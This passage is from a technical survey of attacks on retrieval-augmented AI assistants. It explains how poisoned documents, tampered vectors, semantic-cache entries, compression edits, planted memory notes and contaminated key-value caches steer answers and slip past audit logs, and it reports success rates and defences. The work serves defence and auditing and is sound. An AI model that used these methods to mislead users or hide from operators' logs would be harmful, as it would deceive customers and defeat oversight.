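The same experiments produced success rates from 46.7% to 93.3% across five language models, and 0% in 25 attempts on a general-knowledge collection. These samples are small, so no successes in 50 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%, and none in 25 with up to about 11%. General-knowledge collections are not inherently safe, since Zou and colleagues had success rates above 90% on passages from Wikipedia. Success depends on the attack, the retriever and the model, so the 2024 figure of about 90% describes a simple pipeline and shouldn't be applied to others.

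A success rate also gives little information about individual answers. *Prevented is Not Protected* (2026) proposes saving four matched answers for each question when testing a defence. Evaluators can then check whether the defence prevented the attack, how it changed answers drawn from clean documents, and whether the answer depended on the passages.

Knowing the index version helps an auditor find a planted page after the event only if the shop has kept dated copies of its index. The auditor can then run Tuesday's query on last week's copy and see which passages in Tuesday's results are new. This comparison can't distinguish a planted page from a supplier's honest update, and it will miss a planted page that was already in the oldest copy.

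### Stored vectors that no longer match their text

In all of these attacks, the vector stored for the planted text is that text's actual embedding. But an index stores text and vectors as separate data, and a vector can stop matching its text.

An intruder with access to the shop's database could change the policy's stored vector from $(4, 3)$ to $(4, -3)$. Its score for the laptop question would fall from 0.960 to 0, and the policy would drop out of the results. Its text would be unchanged, so a search of the document store would find nothing wrong. Palanisamy and colleagues list tampering with a local index as one threat to systems that store documents on users' devices, which are monitored less. An outsider who can only plant text can't change a stored vector directly.

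Such an outsider might still manage it if the pipeline stores a page's address and vector but fetches the text again for each request. The attacker could publish a harmless page about laptop returns, wait for the shop to index it, and then rewrite it. The retriever would still rank the page by its old content, but the model would read the new text.

A mismatch can also arise without an attacker. The positions in a vector mean different things in different embedding models, so the cosine between a query embedded by a new model and a passage embedded by an old one isn't useful. If the shop changes models and its update program fails to re-embed some passages, those passages may become almost impossible to find. The database will usually reject vectors of the wrong length but accept ones of the right length from the wrong model.

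No published work seems to measure how often either kind of mismatch occurs or changes an answer, but an operator can address both with simple checks. Recording the embedding model's version with every vector and query exposes a half-finished change of model. The operator can then re-embed a sample of the stored texts and compare the results with the stored vectors, allowing for rounding.

How well sampling works depends on how many vectors are wrong. If a share $f$ of them don't match, a random sample of $n$ contains at least one with probability of about

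$$1 - (1 - f)^n.$$

If an update missed 5% of the passages, a sample of 100 would reveal the problem more than 99% of the time, but if an intruder altered one vector in a million, a sample of 1,000 would find it only about one time in a thousand. Checking the passages that the retriever returned would catch a vector moved towards a question, but not the policy's vector, because the retriever never returned the policy. To catch that change, the operator has to check the whole index or check important documents first.

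Re-embedding won't detect ordinary corpus poisoning, because the planted text matches its stored vector. It also fails if someone has tampered with the embedding model, since the model would produce the same bad vectors again. If a hosted model's provider has withdrawn the old version, re-embedding with it is impossible. Keeping extra copies of vectors also adds a risk, because embeddings can leak information about the text they represent.

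### Answers from a semantic cache

Some systems skip the search for passages when a question resembles an earlier one. They use a semantic cache, which stores past questions with their embeddings and answers. The cache compares a new question's embedding with the stored ones and returns the old answer if the highest cosine similarity reaches a threshold $\tau$. The language model doesn't run in that case, so there is no prompt to log.

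In the shop, an attacker could ask a question on Monday that is close to the laptop question but has extra wording that leads the assistant to answer "no". On Tuesday, a customer asks the ordinary question and receives Monday's answer from the semantic cache. Tuesday's trace may contain only the question, an embedding step and the reply. OpenTelemetry's April 2026 conventions list no operation for a semantic-cache lookup. The attacker's wording is in Monday's log, if the shop kept it, which makes this an unlinked record.

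In *When Cache Poisoning Meets LLM Systems*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested cache poisoning by an attacker with only an ordinary user's access. The default similarity threshold is 0.8 for GPTCache, an open-source semantic cache, and for Microsoft's Azure, and 0.75 for Amazon's AWS. The attack succeeded in 88% of attempts on GPTCache, 82% on AWS, 89% on Azure and 87% on Alibaba's service. On GPTCache, an attacker with no knowledge of the embedding model also poisoned 95.7% of similar questions, so victims did not have to use the attacker's exact wording.

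A stricter similarity threshold helped only above 0.95, where the cache becomes much less useful. The attack failed more often when the cache already held questions very similar to the target, because one of those could match instead of the planted entry. The attacker may also have to plant the answer repeatedly, since GPTCache holds 1,000 entries by default and drops the oldest, and Alibaba's entries expire after ten seconds. These short lifetimes mean that the entry behind a bad answer is often gone before an auditor receives the complaint.

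The stored question can even be about a different subject from the victim's. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compare the embedding to a hash, a short code that a program computes from data and uses to look it up, in *From Similarity to Vulnerability*. In a secure hash, a tiny change to the input produces an unrelated code, which makes it hard to find two inputs with the same code. A semantic cache lacks that protection because it needs similar questions to match. An attacker can therefore search for a question with a different meaning whose embedding is close enough to the victim's to match.

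The attack made 86.9% of benign questions match a planted entry on GPTCache, 80.6% on AWS and 88.3% on Azure. The system's own model wrote each stored answer in reply to the attacker's question, and the attacker never edited the answers. The match rate was more than 92% when the attacker prepared the question on the same embedding model as the target's, and ranged from 49.8% to 86.9% on a different one. In one case study, a customer asked a financial agent about market news and a planted entry triggered an order to sell shares.

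Zhang, Liu and colleagues also give a lower limit on the share of wrong answers. Let $h$ be the probability that a question matches a stored entry and $v$ the probability that the entry's answer would be right for it. Then

$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{match}) \geq 1 - \frac{v}{h}.$$

If an entry matches 4% of questions but its answer is right for only 3%, at least a quarter of its matches are wrong, whether or not anyone is attacking. Wrong matches seem to be common in ordinary traffic. In *Similarity Is Not Validity*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) replayed 63,796 prompts from LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots, at a threshold of 0.90. In 84.2% of matches, the benchmark's labels put the two prompts in different groups, so the stored answer counted as invalid. A wrong cached answer is therefore only weak evidence of an attack.

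### Tracing and checking a cached answer

The most useful addition to the log is a record of which cache entry was used. Tuesday's record should contain the entry's identifier, the stored question's text, the similarity score and the identifier of the request that created the entry. The auditor could then connect the customer's "no" directly to the attacker's question on Monday. If sampling removed Monday's trace, the auditor couldn't use the request identifier to find the question, unless the cache keeps its own copy of the text for as long as traces are kept.

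Identifying the entry doesn't show whether its answer is wrong, and reading the stored question may not either. Wu and colleagues tried filters that looked for improbable wording (average $F_1$ of 0.37), reworded the question (0.53) or classified it as malicious (0.50). A check of whether the stored answer followed naturally from the new user's question scored 0.87.

Zhang, Yao and colleagues compare the stored question with the new one. A poisoned question usually consists of a paraphrase of the target plus extra content that steers the answer, so removing the extra content should bring it closer to the new question. For a stored question $k$, a new question $q$ and an embedder $E$, they delete various parts of $k$ to get shorter versions $s$ and compute the deletion gain:

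$$DG(k, q) = \max_s \cos(E(s), E(q)) - \cos(E(k), E(q)).$$

Cutting part of a benign paraphrase usually lowers its similarity, so its gain is near zero or negative. However, harmless additions such as "please answer briefly" also produce a positive gain. A second test therefore checks whether the deleted words affected the stored answer, and the cache rejects the match only if both tests flag it.

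The method blocked 82.0% to 98.2% of poisoned entries across three kinds of attack, at a setting that wrongly rejected about 5% of good matches. When the attacker knew the victim's question and optimised directly against the check, the method reduced the attack's success rate from 58.7% to 8.7%. The method relies on the stored question containing everything the attacker wrote. If the shop's cache stored only the rewritten query, and the steering text came from an earlier turn of the chat, there would be nothing suspicious to delete.

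Before serving a stored answer, *LaCache* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) generates the first 20 tokens of a fresh one and compares them with the start of the stored one. On two main attacks, this check reduced the share of successfully planted entries that later questions matched from 79%–95% to at most 4%, while 85% to 93% of harmless paraphrases still matched. Attacks that put a correct answer before the harmful content got through in 17.0% of attempts.

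A wrong answer that resembles the right one is harder for this check to catch. In the shop, "You have 7 days to return it" would look very much like "You have 14 days to return it". Liang and colleagues exclude subtle misinformation from their guarantee, and when Zhang, Yao and colleagues tested the method on fluent questions that elicited false facts, it blocked only 39.3% of them. The difference from the original tests probably comes from the kind of answer planted, since those tests also included adverts, malicious links and refusals.

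The shop could also give each customer a separate cache, so that one customer's entries can't reach another. But few people ask the same question twice, so most of the savings would disappear. Separate caches also wouldn't protect against a planted page, because the model could read the page while answering an honest customer, and the cache would then store the false answer under that customer's question.

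## Context compression: when the model does not read the logged text

Many pipelines shorten the selected passages before the generator reads them, so a customer can get the wrong answer even when the retriever and reranker work correctly. Suppose the returns policy ranks first and includes this text: "The shop does not accept returns of opened electronics, with one exception. Customers may return an opened laptop within 14 days of delivery." A compressor that keeps the first 40% of these 23 words leaves only "The shop does not accept returns of opened electronics", and the generator answers "no".

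The logged candidate list ranks the policy first, and the document store has the correct text, including the exception. An auditor with only those two records would probably conclude that the model ignored a clear policy. The real explanation is in the compressed text, which the pipeline may never have logged.

*Compression Method Matters* (2026) defines a probability that a given instruction survives compression. For a compressor that keeps only the beginning of a text, survival depends entirely on position. If the text has $n$ tokens and the compressor keeps a share $r$ of them, a clause that ends at position $b$ survives whole only if

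$$b \leq \lfloor rn \rfloor.$$

The laptop exception is at the end of the passage, so any cut from the end removes some or all of it. Exceptions usually come after the rules they qualify, so this kind of cut tends to keep the rule and lose the exception.

### Dropping words and sentences

Most compressors choose what to delete more carefully. Yun and Kim (2026), in *IterCOMP*, describe the main approaches. Selective Context discards tokens that carry little information, and LLMLingua discards those that are easy to predict. A common measure of a token's information is

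$$I(x_i) = -\log_2 p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}),$$

where $p$ is the probability that a language model gives the token after reading the text before it. A token with a probability of 1/2 carries 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/64 carries 6 bits. After "The shop does", the word "not" is easy to guess, so a compressor that drops everything under 2 bits might delete it. The model would then read something like "shop accept returns opened electronics", which is the opposite of the rule.

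LLMLingua-2 instead uses a classifier to decide which tokens to keep. Other methods, including Yun and Kim's, select whole sentences. These methods can drop an exception that has its own sentence, though they can't remove a "not" from a sentence they keep. Some methods also take the user's question into account, which makes them more likely to keep the sentence about laptops. The same policy can then be compressed differently for every request.

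All of these methods leave text that an auditor can read and compare with the source. Whether that text is in the log depends on where compression happens. If the shop's program compresses the passages before calling the model, a trace that records prompts contains the compressed version. If a separate service compresses the prompt after the tracing library has recorded it, the log contains the complete policy even though the model received only the compressed version.

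Compression causes errors even without an attacker. *Compression Beyond the Uncompressed* (Guo, Zhang and Ren, 2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter model on five question-answering collections, with five passages per question. On average, 64.6% of the model's responses contained the correct answer when it read the full passages, compared with 53.8% when LLMLingua-2 had shortened them to a quarter of their length. According to *Lost in Compression*, compressors trained on English damage texts in other languages more than English texts.

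Agents depend on compression because their histories grow quickly. In a simulated shopping task described in *AGORA* (2026), the history can exceed 100,000 tokens by step 30. If a compressor shortens the whole prompt, it can remove the operator's instructions as well as retrieved text. In *Control Under Compression* (2026), a general-purpose token compressor did not reliably preserve the instructions that agents needed to operate their tools.

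### Attacks on a text compressor

*CompressionAttack* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an outsider could cause such losses on purpose. The attacker edits public content that an agent will retrieve, such as a web page or a tool's description, and can see the final response but not the language model's weights. Slight changes to the spelling, punctuation or wording change which words the compressor keeps. The edits don't need to contain any instruction to the model.

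In one task, Llama 3.1 8B read descriptions of five products and recommended one. The compressor was Selective Context or LLMLingua. Edits meant to make the model abandon its original choice succeeded in 92% to 98% of cases, and edits meant to make it choose a particular other product succeeded in 63% to 70%. The measured rate without any edits was 22%, because compression alone sometimes changed the outcome.

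In another task, the attacker edited a background passage and the model answered a question about it. Any wrong answer counted as a success. The success rates were 55% to 80%, while the model answered wrongly 15% of the time when the passage was unedited. Across six models, the average success rate on this task ranged from 77% for Llama 2 7B to 40% for Qwen3 32B. Liu and colleagues attribute the lower rates to greater scale and ability, but the figures only partly fit that explanation. The rate for Llama 3 70B was 66%, barely below the 68% for Llama 3 8B, while the rate for the much smaller Qwen3 14B was 45%. In the product task, the attacker could still make each model abandon its choice at least 85% of the time.

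Automatic filters rarely caught the edits. Tests for improbable wording, two models trained to resist planted instructions, and GPT-5 acting as a reviewer each detected at most 17% of them in any setting. Automatic checks on a log that holds only the text before compression would therefore probably miss most of the edits. However, the filters examined only that text and did not compare it with the compressor's output. The published examples also contain misspellings and stray punctuation, which a person reading the page might notice.

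Liu and colleagues also changed which tool an agent selected in the coding assistants Cursor and Cline, with GPT-5 as the model. They had connected LLMLingua to Cursor themselves, so the demonstration doesn't show that Cursor's ordinary users are exposed. Their later paper, *When Compression Becomes an Attack Surface* (2025), is about attackers who cannot inspect the compressor.

As in packing, a planted page could crowd out the returns policy. If a compressor keeps a fixed share of the whole prompt, a page full of hard-to-predict words could take up that space without mentioning returns. *Out of Sight* (Wang, 2026) proposes a compression-aware way for websites to protect their content from agents that crawl them, and a page protected this way might also disturb the shop's pipeline as a side effect.

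### Summaries and memories that replace their source

A summariser writes new text, so an auditor can't line it up word for word with the original. "Opened items are final sale" shares almost no wording with the shop's policy, and someone has to judge whether it means the same thing. (Some systems keep a summary's key-value cache as well as its text, which creates separate problems.)

Many assistants also save short notes about a user, called memories, during one conversation and add them to the prompt in a later one. The later prompt contains the note but not whatever led to it. An auditor who finds "The customer accepts that opened laptops are final sale" in a prompt can't tell from the note whether the customer ever agreed to this.

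Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, measured how well an outsider can plant such a note. The attacker controls a document that the user gives to the assistant, such as a web page or a shared file, but cannot access the memory store or the later conversation. The planted notes were false statements about the user, such as that the user prefers a certain brand of drinks or wants exported files uploaded to a particular address.

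The attack works only if the assistant stores the note, retrieves it later and acts on it:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{stored}) \cdot P(\text{retrieved} \mid \text{stored}) \cdot P(\text{used} \mid \text{retrieved}).$$

The table gives these rates for notes about the user's preferences, beliefs and similar matters. The assistants wrote the notes themselves, and the later conversation was on a related subject.

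| Model | Stored | Retrieved if stored | Used if retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 94% | 42% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 92% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 91% | 69% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 90% | 83% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 91% | 78% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 95% | 85% |

For GPT-5.5, the three rates multiply to about 50%. Pulipaka and colleagues estimated that, over the complete chain, the planted note affected 41% to 74% of related conversations, depending on the model. For notes meant to change an agent's actions, such as its use of tools, the range was 3% to 66%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored only 6.5% of the notes about actions. In conversations on unrelated subjects, the first kind of note succeeded at most 1% of the time, and notes about actions at most 5%.

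A planted note has no effect until a later conversation makes it relevant. In the experiments, "later" meant a new conversation without the original document, rather than a set number of days. The rates therefore don't show how long a note stays effective, although it could presumably last as long as the memory store keeps it.

Better instructions to the assistant blocked most of these notes at first. One set, refined by a program against the attack, cut the storage rate to 6.2% or less on every model. When the attack adapted to those instructions, its success on Kimi K2.6 rose from 6.2% to 64.6% for notes about preferences and beliefs.

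If an operator logs full prompts, the record of the later conversation includes the note but does not link it to the document behind it, which belongs to an earlier conversation. Some memory systems, such as Mem0, write notes with a separate program after the assistant has replied, and the trace of the reply may not include that program's work. A note also looks like an ordinary preference, so an auditor has little reason to search for its origin. As with a semantic cache, the operator can store each note with the identifiers of the request and document that produced it.

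### Learned vectors in place of text

Soft compression leaves nothing that a person can read. A compressor $C_\phi$ turns a passage of $n$ tokens into $m$ vectors,

$$C_\phi(x_1, \dots, x_n) = (e_1, \dots, e_m), \qquad e_j \in \mathbb{R}^d, \quad m \ll n.$$

In Guo and colleagues' system, $m = \lfloor n/16 \rfloor$, so a 480-token passage becomes 30 vectors. The compressor is a language model that reads the passage followed by $m$ special tokens. Its last-layer hidden states at those $m$ positions become the vectors.

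Nobody can write down the correct vectors for a passage, so designers train these systems through the text that a model produces from the vectors. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ArcAligner*, first train theirs to reproduce the passage by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid e_1, \dots, e_m, x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}).$$

This loss is small when the model gives a high probability to each original token. The system then trains on questions, with the correct answer as the target instead of the passage.

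Guo and colleagues train their compressed system on question answering rather than reconstruction. A second model answers questions from the full passages. When it answers correctly, the compressed system learns to match its probabilities. When it answers incorrectly, reinforcement learning rewards the compressed system for any answer that contains the correct one.

Guo and colleagues mainly use a compression ratio of 16, and Li, Jiang and colleagues use 24. Their comparisons include soft compressors with ratios from 4 to 128. The 128-fold system, xRAG, gives the generator a converted version of the passage's retrieval embedding. Other earlier designs include gist tokens and ICAE.

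High compression ratios don't always reduce accuracy. Guo and colleagues' system scored more than two points above the full-text model on average, but they had trained only the compressed system on these tasks. In tests by Li, Jiang and colleagues, accuracy fell from 44.6% with full text to 37.0% with compression on one collection of ordinary questions, but rose from 22.6% to 33.4% on one that required combining several facts.

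Soft compression shortens the model's input but takes more storage than the text it replaces. With 4,096 numbers per vector and two bytes per number, 30 vectors take up about 246 kilobytes, compared with about two kilobytes for 480 tokens of text. The vectors could in principle encode the passage many times over, so any information lost is information the compressor has not learned to keep.

In Guo and colleagues' system, the vectors depend only on the passage and the compressor, so an operator can compute them once and reuse them for every question. As with embeddings, a log that identifies the exact passage and the compressor's version is enough to recompute them. This fails if the shop corrects its policy on Wednesday but keeps the old vectors, because Thursday's log would point to the corrected text while the model would still be answering from the old text.

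There is little evidence on attacks against soft compressors. Liu and colleagues tested two older ones, ICAE and AutoCompressors, with models of about 7 billion parameters. Their attack made the model abandon its preferred product in 80% to 96% of cases and choose a specific alternative in 35% to 46%. It also raised the share of questions answered incorrectly from 16% to between 73% and 86% with ICAE, and from 37% to between 89% and 98% with AutoCompressors.

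These rates don't apply to an outsider who can only publish a page, because the attacker had full access to the compressor and adjusted the numbers that represented the input text instead of choosing real words. One of the models also sometimes returned an empty reply, which would count under the study's formulas as abandoning a product or giving a wrong answer. The experiments show that someone with full access to a soft compressor can steer its output, but 2026 systems and text-only attackers remain largely untested.

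### Compression that exposes an attack

Compression can also help defend against jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a forbidden request, often in a long story, to get past a model's safety training. *Protecting Your LLMs with Information Bottleneck* (2024) proposed a trained extractor that passes only the essential part of such a prompt to the model.

In *SecurityLingua*, Li, Ahn and colleagues (2025) trained a compressor on 221,000 benign and malicious examples to pick out the words that express what the user wants. In their illustration, it reduces a long role-play about a detective novel to a request for a plan to sell illegal goods online. The system adds that request to the model's system prompt and leaves the original prompt intact. They report that this defends effectively against jailbreaks with little overhead. In one example, the general-purpose compressor LLMLingua-2,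 which was not trained to find hidden requests, had trouble separating the request from the surrounding story.

This result is compatible with the success of attacks on compressors. A compressor designed to save tokens may keep words that are hard to predict, and an attacker can supply such words. SecurityLingua was trained on malicious examples and deletes nothing from the prompt, so its mistakes can mislead the model but can't remove the laptop exception. It also addresses a different threat, that of disguised requests. A supplier's page containing the false claim "opened laptops are final sale" has no such request to extract. An operator who uses this kind of defence should log the extracted request, since the model reads it too.

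Tests can make compression look safer than it is. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models under Visual Token Compression* examined models that compress the vectors representing an image. Existing attacks targeted the full set of vectors, which made the compressed models seem robust. An attack aimed at the vectors likely to survive compression was stronger. Similarly, a text compressor that removes today's jailbreaks might do worse against an attacker who knows the text will be compressed.

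### Checking what the model read

The easiest check is to log the compressor's output and version. If the compressor only deletes words, a program can align its output with the source and list what is missing. In the laptop example, the list would include the whole exception. Because the list may contain most of a long passage, an operator could flag only missing numbers, negations and words such as "except" and "unless".

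*Compress the Context, Keep the Commitments* (2026) proposes a stricter procedure for systems that first extract facts and constraints from a text. The procedure checks the original, the extracted items, the compressed version and a reconstruction, and keeps the source's wording when the extraction is uncertain. The paper lists deleted negations and narrowed scope among the failures an attacker might cause.

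Another option is to ask a language model whether the compressed text still contains enough to answer the question. In Yun and Kim's tests, GPT-4o recognised 97.8% of incomplete sets of evidence and 74.0% of complete ones. The incomplete sets lacked a step in a chain of facts, which left a visible gap. A missing exception can leave no visible gap, as in "The shop does not accept returns of opened electronics", which looks like a full answer to the customer's question.

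For soft compression, the operator can have a model turn the vectors back into text, then compare that text with the source. Li, Jiang and colleagues train their system to do this reconstruction, but a system without a reconstruction stage would probably need a separate decoder. If the reconstructed text lacks the exception, the operator has a good reason to give the model the original text instead of the vectors.

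A close match is harder to interpret. In a 500-word policy, a reconstruction that omits one "not" still matches 99.8% of the words. The decoder can also fill gaps with likely wording, because it is a language model. If the vectors had lost the time limit, a decoder trained on returns policies might still write "14 days". The operator can test for this by changing the limit to 17 days in a copy of the policy and compressing that copy. If the reconstruction still has 14 days, the decoder did not get the number from the vectors.

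Li, Jiang and colleagues point out that preserving information doesn't guarantee its effective use in an answer, so the generator may not use the exception even if the vectors contain it. Reconstructing a passage and answering a question are different tasks, and the same vectors can produce an accurate copy of the passage but a wrong answer of "no". An attacker with access to the compressor might try to produce that combination. Liu and colleagues tested defences only on text before compression, so their results don't show whether a reconstruction would have exposed their attack.

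Answering a sample of questions from the uncompressed text tests the outcome directly. *Still There, No Longer Seen* (2026) gives a precise definition for models that read images. Let $c$ be 1 if the model answers an attacked input correctly without compression and 0 otherwise, and let $c_K$ be the same for the compressed input. A compression-specific failure is a case with

$$c = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad c_K = 0,$$

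counted only among inputs that the model answered correctly both ways before the attack. *Less Is More — Until It Breaks* (2026) found failures of this sort that disappeared completely when compression was off. A safety test without compression would therefore miss them.

The shop usually doesn't know the correct answer in advance, but it can compare the two answers and investigate any disagreement. If it checks 2% of requests at random and a badly compressed policy affects 50 customers, the probability that it checks at least one of their requests is $1 - 0.98^{50}$, or about 64%.

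Most disagreements between the full-text and compressed-text answers will have causes other than attacks. Suppose attacks affect 1% of requests and change the answer in 60% of those, while compression alone changes 13% of the other answers. Attacks then account for $0.006/(0.006 + 0.1287)$, or about 4.5%, of all disagreements. The full-text answer may also be the wrong one, as Guo and colleagues' results suggest. Grouping disagreements by document should help, because a fault in a policy's stored vectors can affect every question about that policy. If a planted page misleads the model both in full and after compression, the two answers will agree and the comparison will miss the attack.

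## Key-value caches reused across requests

A passage's stored keys and values depend on the text that came before it, so reusing them for another request can let that earlier text influence the new answer. Two attacks from 2026, HijackKV (July) and R²ECAP (October), show how much an outsider can influence an answer this way.

### How earlier text enters a passage's cache

In the model's first layer, a token's value depends only on the token, because the model computes it from the token's starting vector. Attention then mixes in values from earlier tokens, and the second layer computes its keys and values from the mixture. From that layer on, all the keys and values the system stores for a passage can depend on text outside it.

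For example, in a toy model with one number per token, the passage could be the single word "days", with a starting number of 4. A layer averages the word's number with those of all the words before it, then adds that average to the word's own number. If "days" stands alone, the average is 4 and the layer outputs 8. If a pasted word with the number −6 comes first, the average is (−6 + 4)/2 = −1 and the layer outputs 3. The second layer then stores a value for "days" based on 3 instead of 8, and deleting the pasted word afterwards doesn't change that stored value.

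The residual, as Zhu and colleagues define it, is the difference between a passage's conditioned cache and its plain one, computed without the earlier text. For a text $R_2$ that followed another text $R_1$, it is

$$\Delta_{R_2} = \mathcal{C}^{\text{cond}}_{R_2} - \mathcal{C}^{\text{plain}}_{R_2}.$$

In the toy model, the residual is 3 − 8 = −5.

Moving a passage to a new place in a prompt doesn't remove the residual. Many models mark a token's position by rotating its key through an angle that depends on the position. When a system reuses the passage elsewhere, it rotates each stored key by the difference between the new angle and the old one:

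$$k_{\text{new}} = R(\theta_{\text{new}} - \theta_{\text{old}})\,k_{\text{old}}.$$

This corrects the position but doesn't remove the influence of the earlier text. Zhu and colleagues align both caches to the same position before comparing them, so their residual excludes differences caused only by a shift in position.

Zhang and colleagues put various texts in front of a passage and found that its keys typically changed by about 50% and its values by about 25%, compared with the passage alone. In a separate test, adding noise that changed a cache by 20% was enough to alter the model's output.

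### Matching the whole prefix or only the passage

Whether any of this matters depends on how a system decides that a stored cache fits a new request. The older method, prefix reuse, requires all the preceding text to be identical. vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models, works this way. As Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026), in *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems*, explain, it divides a prompt into blocks of typically 16 tokens and gives each block an identifier

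$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, x_i, e),$$

where $H$ is a hash function, $x_i$ is the block's tokens and $e$ is any extra information the operator adds. Each identifier includes the one before it, so two blocks match only if everything up to that point matches too.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that an attacker without special privileges can't use a prefix cache to change someone else's answer, because reusing a prefix doesn't change the model's internal values, apart from rounding. This conclusion holds only if different texts always get different cache identifiers. Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026) report in *From Token Changes to Task Failures* that researchers have already made these identifiers collide, so that a request read another prompt's blocks.

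Prefix reuse saves little in a retrieval pipeline. The shop's retriever returns different passages in a different order for each question, so the returns policy rarely follows the same text twice. Position-independent reuse solves this by matching a passage, or a fixed-length chunk of one, on its tokens alone, so the identifier becomes $H(x_i)$. Zhang and colleagues report that existing systems of this kind find up to 60% of a prompt in the cache, and they name LMCache as a commercial product that offers position-independent reuse.

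The designers of these systems knew that the stored numbers would be slightly wrong for the new context, but they treated this as a problem of accuracy. Because reuse can cause errors without an attacker, a wrong answer from a reused cache is poor evidence of an attack. In Zhang and colleagues' tests without an attacker, Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered 73% of general-knowledge questions from HotpotQA with no reuse, but only 58% when the system took 30% of the context from the cache. The usual remedy is to recompute some of the reused tokens, typically 10% to 20%, in their new context. Recomputing 10% with a method called CacheBlend raised accuracy to 68%.

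### HijackKV

The attacker chooses a passage that other users are likely to need and writes a text to go before it. Using a private copy of a model, they adjust the text so that the passage's cached keys and values push the model towards a particular wrong answer. They then send the system an ordinary request containing the text followed by the passage, and the system stores the passage's keys and values. When someone else's request contains the same passage, the system reuses those keys and values, even though the attacker's text is not in that request.

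Zhang and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 8B and Qwen3 8B with 200 questions from each of two general-knowledge datasets (HotpotQA and SQuAD) and two medical ones (MedQA and PubMedQA). Each question came with a context that contained the correct answer, and another language model chose a plausible wrong answer for the attacker. By default, the contaminated cache supplied 30% of the context, and the system either recomputed none of it or recomputed 10% by one of three methods.

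The reported average success rate after a single planted request is 94%. Averaging the detailed results shows that this is the share of answers that changed at all, while the model gave the attacker's chosen answer about 90% of the time. The table compares this with harder conditions, all on HotpotQA and averaged over the same four ways of reusing the cache.

| Condition | Answer changed | Attacker's answer given |
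|---|---|---|
| Main test, three models and four datasets | 94% | 90% |
| Contaminated cache supplies only 10% of the context | 69% | 67% |
| 1,024 unrelated tokens before the question | 67% | 55% |
| 2,048 unrelated tokens before the question | 63% | 47% |
| Attack prepared on Llama 3.1 8B, used on Llama 3.3 70B | 75% | 37% |
| Attack prepared on Llama 3.1 8B, used on Qwen3 4B | 88% | 11% |

The unrelated tokens simulate conversation turns that come between the contaminated passage and the question. They weaken the attack, but doubling their number from 1,024 to 2,048 weakened it by only eight percentage points.

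The last two rows cover an attacker who doesn't know which model the shop runs. Many answers still change, but fewer become the one the attacker wanted. Zhang and colleagues suggest that smaller models represent text too differently from the practice model for the attacker to steer them precisely. Their results only partly support this. Llama 3.2 3B was slightly less accurate on the task than Qwen3 4B, yet it gave the attacker's answer 44% of the time. The attack probably also works better when the target model belongs to the same family as the practice model.

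Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the attack needs a specially prepared text. A prepared text of 32 tokens in front of the passage made the model give the attacker's answer every time, while 32 random tokens never did. A short plain instruction to give that answer worked 17.5% of the time, and a longer passage of ordinary misinformation worked 23.5% of the time. The misinformation result matters because supplying such text requires no technical skill or bad intent. A customer who pastes an outdated forum post above a shop's returns policy and asks whether the post is still true could contaminate the policy's cache by accident.

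The attack can succeed even if the victim doesn't use the wording the attacker expected. When Zhang and colleagues rephrased each question in five ways, success stayed at 94%. They also contaminated shared instruction files for a coding assistant, which corrupted 95.5% of the programs it wrote. Choosing tokens randomly gave little protection there, and success was still 92% at the most random setting. However, these tests don't show how a cache prepared for one question affects other questions about the same passage.

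The victim's log contains none of the attacker's text, which is in another user's log with nothing linking the two. Searching for it could be slow, since any earlier request that contained the policy might have filled the cache. If the operator logs when the system created each cache entry, the auditor can search only the requests processed at that moment.

### Getting a contaminated passage into the cache

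The success rates above assume that the attacker's version of the passage is in the cache when the victim's request arrives, but an honest user's request may have cached a clean version first. Popular passages are the most likely to reach a victim, but also the most likely to be cached clean already. Zhang and colleagues therefore think the attack suits moderately shared material, such as internal documents or code files. An attacker would also have an opening when a shop revises its returns policy, because no clean version of the new wording is cached until someone asks about it.

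An attacker can try to find out whether a passage is already cached, and in preliminary tests Zhang and colleagues did this from a single query with 81.4% accuracy. But the query can put a clean copy of the passage in the cache, which prevents the attack.

The cache's rule for deleting entries also matters. A cache that deletes its oldest entries first regularly removes even popular passages, which gives the attacker another chance to insert a contaminated copy. A cache that keeps recently or frequently used entries makes a clean copy hard to displace, but it would also protect a contaminated copy already in the cache.

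The papers also disagree somewhat about which systems are exposed. Zhang and colleagues say that HijackKV applies less to pipelines that split documents into chunks and encode each chunk independently, because the attacker's text can't affect caches computed from each chunk alone. Zhu and colleagues describe CacheBlend as this kind of system, but Zhang and colleagues used its recomputation method on caches filled by live requests. Their results show that the method doesn't remove contamination, but not that every installation of CacheBlend accepts contaminated caches in the first place.

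### Recomputing, pruning and refusing a cache

Recomputing more of the passage in the victim's own context reduces the attack's success. Zhang and colleagues compared two ways of choosing which tokens to recompute. The first combines the rules that CacheBlend and a similar system, EPIC, use to protect accuracy. The second picks the tokens that receive the most attention from the user's question. The table shows overhead relative to the combined method at 20%.

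| Share of reused tokens recomputed | Combined method: attack success | Cost | Attention method: attack success | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 73% | 1.0 | 49.5% | 1.15 |
| 40% | 54.5% | 1.8 | 35.5% | 2.1 |
| 60% | 29% | 2.6 | 22.5% | 3.0 |
| 80% | 11.5% | 3.5 | 13% | 4.0 |

At 80%, the combined method lets through about one attack in nine, and the system has lost most of the computational saving that justified reuse. The attention method is the better choice at low percentages, because at 20% it stops more attacks than the combined method does at 40% and uses less computation.

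Partial recomputation probably works slowly because the recomputed tokens still attend to tokens that were not recomputed. In the toy model, a recomputed word would average its own clean number with its neighbour's contaminated one. An attacker can also prepare for the defence by including recomputation in practice runs. When Zhang and colleagues did this, attack success rose by up to 19%, and the attack remained effective even if the real system used a different recomputation method or ratio.

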